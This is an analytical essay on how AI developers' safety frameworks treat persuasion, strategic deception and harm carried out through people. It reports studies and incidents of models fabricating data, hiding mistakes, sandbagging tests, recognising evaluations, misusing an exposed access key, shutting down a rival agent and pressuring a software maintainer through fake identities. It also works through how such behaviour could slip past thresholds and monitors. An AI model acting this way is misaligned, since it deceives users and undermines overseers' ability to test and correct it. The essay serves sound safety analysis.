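Persuasion with facts is not always harmful, and teachers and doctors need to be good at it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people evidence they can weigh, from manipulation, which gets around their ability to reason. The Google DeepMind researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from whether it succeeded.

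The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. Participants discussed public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. In one condition, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In another, it had the same kind of goal but no such instructions, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent information. A third group read cards that also favoured one side, which is a stricter comparison than a neutral conversation because the model had to outdo other one-sided material.

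Participants then made small decisions that they believed were real, such as giving up part of their bonus to support a cause or to try a supplement. The results varied by topic:

- On finance, both versions of the model changed more people's beliefs than the cards did, and more people staked their bonus on the strategy they had chosen.
- On public policy, both did better than the cards on most measures, including willingness to sign a petition, but not on donations.
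- On health, the openly manipulative version reversed more people's preferences than the cards did. The other version was less effective than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had.

The model's built-in caution on medical topics and the unusually persuasive health cards may partly explain the weak health result. Results in India differed from those in the two Western countries on most measures. A developer that tested only political persuasion on Americans could therefore misjudge the danger on other topics or in other countries.

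In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% without those instructions. Yet the model was usually about as successful with the instructions as without them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, while disparaging other groups was associated with larger ones. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made. But the pattern suggests that counting manipulative tactics is a poor way to predict influence.

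The list of eight tactics may also have a blind spot, because it includes false promises and false urgency but not false factual claims in general. A model that persuaded people with many rapid claims, a third of them wrong, could be very effective yet score low on tactics. Google DeepMind's approach can still detect such a model because it also measures whether the persuasion succeeds, which is a good reason to keep both measures.

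How often models try to persuade is a separate matter, and developers can influence it through training. FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* describes tests from August 2025 in which leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost always complied when asked to argue for conspiracy theories. They complied less often on plainly harmful topics, but even the most cautious model sometimes did. In later tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved, while Google's had got worse, even though Google is the developer among the three with a manipulation threshold. This is possible because the threshold concerns the ability to manipulate at severe scale and doesn't specify how a model below it should respond.

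Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) already lists manipulation as one of four risk domains, alongside weapons, cybersecurity and AI research. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) explains that the company bases its model tests on studies with human participants, but cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the world. This is the main obstacle to setting a convincing threshold, because the threshold depends on severe harm, which the experiments cannot ethically cause.

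### From changed minds to mass harm

Suppose a hostile group uses a model to talk people out of getting an effective vaccine against a contagious disease, and each person who refuses because of the campaign runs an extra 1 in 250 risk of dying. To cause 2,000 deaths, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, the campaign would have to bring about 500,000 refusals. That would take 25 million conversations if one in 50 changes a decision, or 5 million if one in ten does. Infections passed on to others would reduce the number of refusals and conversations needed, but nobody knows the true success rate.

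At 14 minutes each, 25 million conversations would take nearly 6 million hours, or about 3,000 people working full time for a year. A government could have hired that many people in 2021 but a small extremist group could not, so the model might make the outcome "net new" in OpenAI's sense even if it argued no better than a person. The group would need some ordinary software to deliver the messages, but the model's decisive contribution would be the conversations.

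The harm from persuasion comes from what people do, so changing their opinions is not enough. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, in which models encouraged participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. To count as having signed, participants had to go to another website and enter their name and email address.

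In the study with experts, Claude Opus 4.6 also drew larger donations than professional canvassers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while the canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for seven years, raised it by about 7 pence.

However, the conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most action. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first petition experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. The experiments could easily have missed a moderate relationship, because they had so few conditions and all eight strategies raised signatures by similar amounts. Still, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions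 but the least effective way to get them to sign.

Models changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support a petition, but increased signing mostly among those who did. In the vaccine scenario, the people easiest to influence might therefore be those who already have doubts but have not yet decided to act on them. A test that measured only opinion could miss this effect. However, signing a petition and giving away part of £1 are small acts, and neither experiment shows how often people would change a serious medical decision.

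**How long the effect lasts.** In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained after one month. In the study with experts, researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A separate follow-up on donations found no lasting effect after about four and a half months.

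This is a serious obstacle to changing a country's politics with one conversation per person. It matters less in the vaccine scenario, where the change has to last only until an appointment a few weeks away. It would hardly matter in a financial panic, since a bank run can do its damage within days. Such cases are the main exception to Google DeepMind's argument that manipulation causes harm slowly. Repeated conversations might also maintain the effect, but the researchers have not tested this.

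Persuasion at scale also depends on whether the model can reach enough people. The participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14-minute conversations are hard to reproduce elsewhere, and note that differences in reach tend to matter more than differences in persuasiveness. Most people would ignore a stranger who wanted to discuss vaccines. If one in 100 replied and stayed long enough, 25 million conversations would require 2.5 billion approaches, and messaging services would have many chances to block the accounts.

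The experiments also had nobody come back the next day to argue the opposite. In the scenario, people would hear from doctors, relatives and public health officials, and might ask another AI system. A stranger's advantage in an experiment may not hold against someone the listener trusts. If both sides of a dispute use similar models, much of the effect could cancel out.

Labels would probably help less than that competition. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that telling people a message came from AI does not make it less persuasive. In their own study, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relationship with whether participants felt the other side had made things up. This evidence weakens OpenAI's case for addressing persuasion by better informing people about where content comes from, at least when the content is a conversation.

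These conditions make the scenario possible but hard to bring about. There is good evidence that models can change opinions and prompt small actions, and fair evidence that the effect lasts for weeks. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the combination of mass reach, serious decisions and weak opposition that severe harm would require. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that persuasion is less urgent than biological weapons. That would justify giving persuasion a high threshold or a research category, but not leaving it without either.

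### When the persuader already has an audience

Reaching people is the hardest condition for an outsider to meet, but whoever controls a popular assistant has largely met it already. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and they start the conversations themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if everyone has access to equally persuasive models, power could shift to the companies that build them, because those companies decide which positions their models will argue for. A government that can pressure such a company could gain the same influence.

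Competing messages would also offer less protection if many people relied on one assistant to tell them what the other side thinks. That assistant could repeat the same slant in conversation after conversation, and no experiment has yet measured the effect of that repetition. People might notice the slant and switch to a rival, but only if a rival existed and they could compare the two assistants' answers.

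Misuse thresholds are poorly suited to cases where a company's own leaders decide to use a model for manipulation. Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards for manipulation before a model's external release, and considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff. Those controls can stop a rogue employee but would not stop the company's leaders, who also judge whether the safeguards are adequate. The leaders would not need a more capable model. A new instruction to an existing one could be enough, and no capability test, in coding or in persuasion, would detect any change.

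## Strategic deception

In strategic deception, a model misleads the people it works for to reach a goal they did not give it, whereas in the earlier cases a person or company chose to use a model to mislead others. The model might report that a safety check passed when it failed, leave an awkward fact out of a briefing, or deliberately do badly on a test.

### Ability and propensity

Unlike misuse, deception by the model itself needs a propensity as well as an ability, and a model can have one without the other.

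Developers worry about a model keeping up a false account through a long task while people look for signs of it. This is harder than writing a false sentence when told to, which any leading model can do. Anthropic's term for the ability to sustain such deception is "covert capabilities". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), an outside analysis of Anthropic's August Risk Report, quotes the company's definition as the ability "to intentionally undermine the various oversight mechanisms" it relies on.

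A threshold based only on how well a model can lie without being caught can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose two models each write a million reports. The first lies in 1 report in 100,000, and 90% of its lies go unnoticed, so about 9 get through. The second lies in 1 report in 500, and only 20% of its lies go unnoticed, but about 400 get through. The second model does more damage, at least until people withdraw it because of the 1,600 lies they catch.

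Propensity is also less stable than ability, so a developer can usually assume that a new version of a model keeps the old one's abilities, but not its honesty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) warns that small amounts of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can significantly change how a model behaves. The company therefore expects nearly every newly fine-tuned model to need at least a partial new check before wide use, except for small patches that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and give no reason to expect a change.

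*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that behavioural tests cannot give strong evidence against scheming, because a future model might take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occur during testing. If a model deceived people on 1 occasion in 10,000, a developer that ran 1,000 test scenarios would have about a 90% chance of seeing no deception. Over 10 million real uses, the model would deceive people about 1,000 times. Running more scenarios solves this only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

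Ability tests are still useful because a model that cannot deceive competently poses little risk of subtle, lasting sabotage, even if it is inclined to deceive. Anthropic accepts that a developer's safety argument may rely heavily on a model's limited abilities while the risk is merely plausible. Once models are capable enough to put those limits in doubt, the developer has to show that the models are unlikely to deceive, or that people would notice in time.

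### False reports and slanted advice

The direct harm comes from people acting on what the model tells them. In a case OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a user asked a routine question about earnings figures in a California county. The model found an exposed access key online and used it without permission, but still couldn't get the figures. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), it then made them up and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for. Finding the key involved software, but the deception was only a false statement about where the numbers came from.

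Anthropic worries that deception could contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, through sabotage. A model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later disaster more likely. In Anthropic's example, a model alters the results of AI safety research. If the chance of a global catastrophe were 2% and such sabotage raised it to 3%, the sabotage would add half as much expected harm as the original danger, even though nobody died at the time.

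### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, makes evaluations unreliable because developers infer what a model can do from what it did in the test. Suppose a model could answer 80% of the questions in a weapons test, and the developer has set a threshold at 70% and an alert at 60%. If the model gives wrong answers to a third of the questions it could have answered correctly, it scores about 53% and triggers neither. The same could happen in a test of hacking, persuasion or AI research.

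A safety margin gives limited protection against deliberate underperformance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, whereas a threshold test is useful only if it gives an upper bound. The commentary recommends adding a margin for what better testing might reveal. A margin works against ordinary error, whose size a developer can estimate from experience, but a model that underperforms on purpose could fall short by any amount.

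The general factor behind test scores offers another check. In the earlier worked example with a correlation of 0.9, a model's score on a dangerous skill usually fell within 0.44 of the value predicted from its coding score. A deliberate drop of one unit would stand out, since only about 1 honest model in 90 would score that far below its prediction. With a correlation of 0.6, about 1 honest model in 10 would. Uneven abilities are normal in AI models, so investigators might reasonably attribute such a drop to chance in that case. The check fails completely if the model also lowers its coding score.

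Coding and AI-research thresholds probably suffer least from this problem. Engineers use the models for software all day, so a model that hid its programming ability would have to perform badly in everyday work as well as in tests, and its developer would have a strong commercial reason to find out why. Google DeepMind's level for accelerating AI research already depends partly on the company's own experience. By contrast, hardly anybody sees how well a model can help with a biological weapon except in special tests. This is a point in favour of coding-centred thresholds, though it doesn't make them a better measure of the other dangers.

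Anthropic also watches for results that don't fit a model's history. If measured ability on risky multi-step tasks peaked early in fine-tuning and then slowly declined without a harmless explanation, the company says it would probably investigate whether the model was deliberately underperforming. It would also ask whether the model seemed much weaker than its size and training method would suggest. These comparisons can expose a sudden drop, but they are less likely to expose a model that underperformed from the start or whose predecessors also underperformed.

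### How the frameworks treat deception

Google DeepMind has a Stealth and Situational Awareness level, one of its lower, "tracked" levels. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model operates, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when its reasoning makes it capable enough of both that, without extra safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The level therefore applies unless the company can rule this out, even if nobody has shown that the model would do it.

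The level is defined by ability, and Google DeepMind considers propensity at the next step. It periodically assesses the remaining risk from a model at this level, including from high-risk uses inside the company. It may accept that risk because its safeguards are good enough, or because the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that significant harm would require. This order is sensible because a quick test of ability decides which models need the harder inquiry. Its weakness is that judgements about propensity depend on tests of behaviour, which a model at this level might by definition recognise.

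Google DeepMind's framework has no critical level for deception and relies on a coding-centred threshold for the most serious form of it. The company expects misalignment to reach a severe scale at its levels for AI research, where it requires a safety case and recommends stronger security. A highly deceptive model that could neither speed up nor automate AI research would stay in the lower tier, even if people based many important decisions on its advice.

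Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for autonomous, goal-directed work and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could, if directed towards that end, carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

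Reliance and access depend on the organisation that uses the model. Anthropic acknowledges this in its table, where the trigger column is headed "Capability or usage threshold". Suppose a company uses a model in January to tidy up meeting notes. In June it lets the same model summarise all its safety tests and recommend which new models to release. The model's test scores are unchanged, but the company may have moved it across the threshold. No evaluation run only on the model could detect that, so somebody has to track what people use it for.

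The wording covers deception that needs no code and doesn't require superhuman ability. The commitments that follow from it are less firm. Anthropic commits to describing its systems' abilities, propensities, monitoring and overall level of risk in its Risk Reports. It expects to keep following its own recommendation to make a strong argument against sabotage, but doesn't guarantee this, because models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

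OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research categories, where a finding does not by itself delay a release. This is odd for sandbagging, because OpenAI's tracked categories depend on models making an honest effort in tests. If a model hid its ability in biology, the biology threshold would fail because of sandbagging, which is only a research category.

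OpenAI does act on behaviour in other ways, and in 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for a deception threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* still raises the concern that models will undermine safeguards in ways that are hard to notice, and finds nothing in the framework's text that connects that research category to OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment.

### What experiments have found

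In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. They defined covert action broadly, to include secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly in tests. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training material and contained more than 180 simulated settings. The rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

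That is roughly a thirtyfold reduction, and it shows that training can greatly change the propensity. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness affected behaviour, as models acted covertly less often when they believed somebody was evaluating them than when they did not. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that test awareness produced part of the improvement.

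Suppose a trained model recognises 80% of the study's scenarios as tests and never acts covertly in those, but does so in 2% of the rest. Its measured rate of covert action would be 0.4% (0.2 × 2%). In comparable real situations that it didn't mistake for tests, the rate would be 2%, five times higher. These figures are invented, and the study's scenarios were unusually tempting, so neither rate describes everyday use.

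Some later evidence comes from work that models did for real users or during training. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI released six reports on behaviour it had seen in the previous six months, including the invented earnings figures. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many instances of the model wrote themselves notes with instructions to hide mistakes from the user. Some of the notes included instructions to invent missing historical data without disclosing it.

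These cases fit the definition of strategic deception only loosely. The models seem to have acted to appear successful at their assigned task, and nothing in the reports suggests a longer plan. The cases show that a model can conceal a failure outside experiments designed to provoke it. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because OpenAI chooses cases for what they teach and prioritises new kinds of behaviour. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* (2026) quotes the company as intending to publish such reports even before it has fully explained or fixed the behaviour.

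Simulations provide clearer examples without code. In case studies published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed leading models in invented high-stakes jobs. One model covertly changed code, but another mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened to them later, and a third helped a user commit fraud. A model can mislabel a transcript without writing code, by reading the text and recording a false judgement about it. The case studies show that models sometimes do such things, but not how often they would in a real job.

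### Anthropic's changing assessment

Anthropic judged the overall risk from the models it had deployed by summer 2025 to be very low but not fully negligible (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). It gave nearly the same rating in its February 2026 Risk Report, when its most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. It believed that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous, consistent goals and could not deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

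ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes tests in which Claude Mythos 5 misled evaluators and users about the quality and completeness of its work. When several agents competed in one workspace, it shut down a rival and hid undesirable behaviour from the evaluation. Anthropic designed these situations to bring out dangerous tendencies, so they show what the model may do under pressure, not what it usually does.

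*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* identifies one claim on which much of Anthropic's argument depends, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The absence of observed plotting is good evidence that no plotting took place if the models lack these capabilities, but poor evidence if they have them. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals, and then finds no sign of any. If such a model is bad at hiding and would have left signs 90% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 1%. If it hides well enough to leave signs only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 8%.

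Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and may recognise tests more often. According to the outside analysis, Anthropic also concedes that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect, and it became less confident in part of its case after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The analysis calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy" but welcomes the attempt to make them explicit.

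Outside review has not yet solved this problem. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. Reviewers who see only the report can find weak reasoning in it but cannot discover that a model has corrupted the underlying results.

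### Whether deception is a non-code route

Much of the danger that developers describe arises in technical work. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to catastrophe, and seven of them arise in AI development, at Anthropic or another company. Models there write code, handle training data and do safety research, and a mistake or a lie can affect the next generation of models. Organisations also give the widest access to the models they trust with software. A strong coding model therefore has more opportunities to deceive and more to gain from each one.

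Anthropic also treats technical weakness as a reason for reassurance. In February, it argued that sabotage was unlikely partly because Opus 4.6 had limited ability in long software tasks. A rising coding score would therefore weaken that argument, as defenders of coding-centred thresholds would expect. But Anthropic tested for sabotage separately rather than inferring the ability to deceive from coding alone, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview's "secret keeping" under its own heading.

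The eighth path, which Anthropic calls decision sabotage within major governments, needs no software. For each path, Anthropic rates how often the model would have to act and how complex the task would be.

| Path | How often the model must act | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Copying itself to an outside computer and operating there | Low for the copying itself | High |
| Running for a long time inside Anthropic without monitoring | Moderate | High |
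| Slanting the information that reaches government decision-makers | High | Moderate |

On these ratings, misleading a government takes less technical skill but more persistence than the two computer-based paths. A programming score would measure the skill better than the persistence.

Suppose a ministry must decide whether AI systems need independent testing before hospitals and power companies may use them. It receives 200 submissions and has a model condense them into two pages for the minister. The model favours fewer checks on systems like itself, so it leaves out the ten submissions with the most damaging evidence, though every sentence in the summary is true. The minister rejects the testing requirement, and some years later a dangerous system that testing would have stopped goes into use.

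The model wrote no program. It had to understand the dispute and judge which evidence would matter to the reader. It needed to influence only one person, which is far easier than persuading millions. An official who read ten of the 200 submissions at random would have about a 41% chance of seeing one of those left out. Even then, the omission might look innocent, since any two-page summary leaves out nearly everything.

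One slanted summary would rarely decide a policy, so Anthropic thinks the model would have to act many times. The company has good reasons to be calm about its own models. In February it considered their lack of a consistent propensity for such behaviour largely sufficient to rule out this risk, and it noted that governments adopt new technology cautiously. Monitoring was only a weak protection, because Anthropic sees much less of how governments use its models than of its own use. Governments may also become less cautious. Anthropic attributed their caution partly to AI's lack of a reputation for reliability, which would improve with each year of good work in other fields.

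The AI-research thresholds require much more capability than this case does, so a model could mislead the minister long before it could replace a company's research staff. A defender of coding tests could reply that any model able to slant advice so skilfully would also be an excellent programmer. That is probably true of today's leading models, but an excellent programmer could still fall below the thresholds. The February report handles the problem better by treating heavy government reliance on any such model as a reason to reopen the report's conclusions.

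The same problem arises with safety evidence inside an AI company. A model that summarises hundreds of test results for the people deciding on a release could make a dangerous successor look safe by describing a serious failure as a minor one. Anthropic already involves a model in this kind of work, since its August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Readers can discount that review because it appears under a separate heading, but they could not discount a model's influence if it had quietly shaped the evidence that the human authors read. In its policy, the company warns that models may one day be responsible for much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and calls for very high standards of evidence at that point. However, it lists this demand in the row for automated AI research, so a model that can summarise well and do little else would not trigger it.

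## Harm carried out through people

A model that cannot lift a box, sign an order or fire a weapon can still bring about these acts through people. For example, if a minister follows a slanted summary, the model only has to choose what to write. In other cases, the model has to find people and keep them working, or someone with power has to decide to use the model.

| Who acts | What the model contributes | What the people contribute | Where the chain can break |
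|---|---|---|---|
| People it pays or tricks | A plan, instructions, and money or a false story | Hands, senses, legal identity, entry to places | A worker refuses or reports the job, a platform blocks it, or somebody cuts off the money |
| People who willingly use it, including insiders and leaders | Skilled work that would otherwise take many helpers | The aim, and the access or authority to pursue it | The model refuses, colleagues notice, or officials and soldiers disobey |
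| Institutions that follow its output | Advice and decisions in large numbers | Legal authority, and the habit of accepting what the model produces | Staff overrule it, voters or customers object, or a court steps in |

### People the model pays or tricks

The best-known early case is a test of GPT-4 that OpenAI described in March 2023, run by the team that later became METR. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The test showed that a model could keep a worker cooperating by inventing a lie, but not that it could manage the hiring alone, because a researcher had to carry out its commands in the web browser.

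By 2026, AI agents were handling much more of the hiring process. Fortune (2026) reported that when Andon Labs, a company that sets up small businesses for AI agents to run, needed a barista for its café, the lead agent posted the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. At the company's shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, chose the stock, and set the prices and opening hours. Luna had a budget of $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to make a profit.

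Luna was worse at managing staff than at hiring them. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna spent months giving one employee warnings and extra training without taking contractual action, and recommended dismissal only after a reminder of its own rules. A co-founder of Andon Labs said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The company is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, so the experiment shows that an agent can recruit with a real company's backing. An agent with a criminal purpose would lack that backing, though it also wouldn't need staff for more than a few hours.

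RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for short physical jobs, opened in February 2026. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 task posts visible on the site on 20 February and found that 99 of them (32.7%) had come through software connections rather than the ordinary web page. People can post through the same connections, so this does not prove that an AI wrote them. Some accounts looked more like agents, including one named "Cursor Agent", after a coding assistant, that posted pieces of a larger job. The site's data labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 who used software connections, so workers had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them.

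Some posters wanted help with fraud or deception, such as opening accounts under false pretences, impersonating someone or getting around login checks. Twelve posts involved reconnaissance or verification, at a median price of $10. Seven simple screening rules, which the site did not have, would have flagged 52 posts with one false alarm. Those 52 posts were 17% of the total. Earlier studies that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary site for hiring people. The definitions differ, but the comparison suggests that the abuse is not new. However, a program can now order it openly, without anyone recruiting accomplices on hidden forums.

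Posts received a median of 29 applications, but there is much less evidence that workers finished any tasks. Requesters had marked only 37 posts as completed, and 35 of those listed no one as hired. One of the researchers did a harmless task and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that hired workers could carry out a crime without knowing it, like members of a heist team who each hear only their own part of the plan. Criminal law usually excuses an unwitting helper and blames the person who gave the instructions. If an AI agent gave the instructions, there may be nobody with criminal intent to blame, since the user might have asked for something lawful or might be anonymous. In another scenario, a user with criminal intent instructs a team of agents that then hire people, which spreads responsibility across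 many parties.

Krook proposes making users and workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, so a court could convict them without proof of intent. This would be harsh on somebody who delivered a parcel in good faith, but it would give workers a reason to ask what a job was for. Workers' suspicion is the main obstacle to an agent's plan to cause harm through people it hires, and dividing the work does not automatically remove it. If a plan needs eight workers and each has a 5% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting it, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If the agent splits the same plan into 40 smaller jobs, each done by a different worker, and the risk per worker stays at 5%, that chance falls to 13%. It returns to about 67% only if the smaller jobs look innocent enough to lower the risk per worker to 1%.

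Causing harm this way takes skill in dividing a plan and writing plausible instructions, but the programming is trivial. So far, agents seem to have ordered jobs more like one Krook quotes from the site, which asked for a stranger to meet a man at a door in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. No public case comes near a catastrophe. The most important steps in a mass-casualty attack are also the hardest to disguise, since a trained biologist would probably recognise a dangerous order.

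### An agent that put pressure on a software maintainer

In July 2026, an agent went further than hiring and tried to deceive a real person into helping it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

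In the worst sequence, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, which required a maintainer's approval. The agent researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent files directly to people, and a member of the public who was suspicious of one file opened it in an isolated environment built for malicious code.

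Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs influenced one another, so these figures are not reliable rates. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

The testing conditions also explain part of the behaviour. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left internet access open, and nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But agents also behaved this way in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI found no resulting harm. It cannot yet say when the agent understood that the people were real.

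This case only partly involves a non-code route. The payload was software, and writing it took the kind of skill that a cyber threshold measures. But the agent also had to get past a person's judgement, which it tried to do by inventing colleagues and applying social pressure. A score for solving the exercise would not have recorded these tactics. AISI found out because its general security monitoring detected the traffic, after the agent had already approached people.

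The human check worked, but AISI considers the margin narrow in several of the cases, with someone's vigilance as the only safeguard. Software maintainers also have more reason than most people to be vigilant, because they know strangers submit malicious code. A clerk who approves shipments or a courier who carries a sealed box has less practice in asking who is really behind a request.

### People who willingly use a model

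A model needs the least skill when the person already wants to act. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen. As Krook recounts, the chatbot called the plan "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence, and the sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of why he acted. Chail was mentally ill and already intended to kill the Queen, so nobody can say whether he would have gone ahead without the encouragement. But the chatbot contributed only a few approving sentences, and no developer would set a capability threshold low enough to include a system that weak.

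A head of government, a general or the chief executive of an AI company could do far more harm than a lone attacker. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argued that advanced AI could help such people seize power. They say a coup has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and their refusal has often stopped a would-be dictator. If AI systems can do these people's work, the plotters no longer need their cooperation.

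AI could make a plot much easier to keep secret by reducing the number of people it needs. If a plot needs 200 people and each has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is under 2%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance rises to 82%.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A leader might openly install AI systems in the army and civil service that obey the leader rather than the law. Someone inside an AI company might secretly train a model to serve them, and that loyalty could persist as the model spreads and helps build its successors. Or a small group might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design.

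The argument is weakest where it depends on the replacement having already happened. Today's armies and police forces consist of people, and a leader with an excellent AI strategist still needs them to hold a capital city. Rivals, courts and foreign governments would also have AI systems and could use them to uncover the plot. The plotters would also have to trust the AI, with few people left to control it, and a system able to take over a country for them might be able to keep power for itself.

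These are good reasons to doubt that a coup of this kind is close, but they don't refute the argument. Governments could replace soldiers and officials with AI for ordinary reasons, such as cost or speed, long before anybody planned a coup. A later leader would then not need the cooperation of people who could refuse. The danger of trusting the AI would deter a careful plotter but not a reckless one, whose attempt would also harm everyone else.

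A coding-centred threshold for automating AI research would give some warning of the third path, since that is how a small group would most plausibly get far ahead of everyone else. Such a threshold could miss the first path, which needs only competent, obedient systems in enough positions. It could also miss the second, because a hidden loyalty comes from training and the model's scores could look entirely normal.

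### What developers require of their own insiders

Google DeepMind relies on the same background checks and access restrictions to prevent insider misuse for manipulation, weapons and hacking, and says it needs no further measures at this stage. The rule is stricter for the AI-research levels, where the company assesses both external releases and high-risk uses inside Google, and the safeguards can include measures to prevent large-scale misuse.

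Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard, but only for a model that crosses its threshold for automated research. The developer should then be able to argue that its models could not significantly help even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access to cause a catastrophe. The argument must cover internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products, and insiders who modify a model without permission. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy and controls to stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it.

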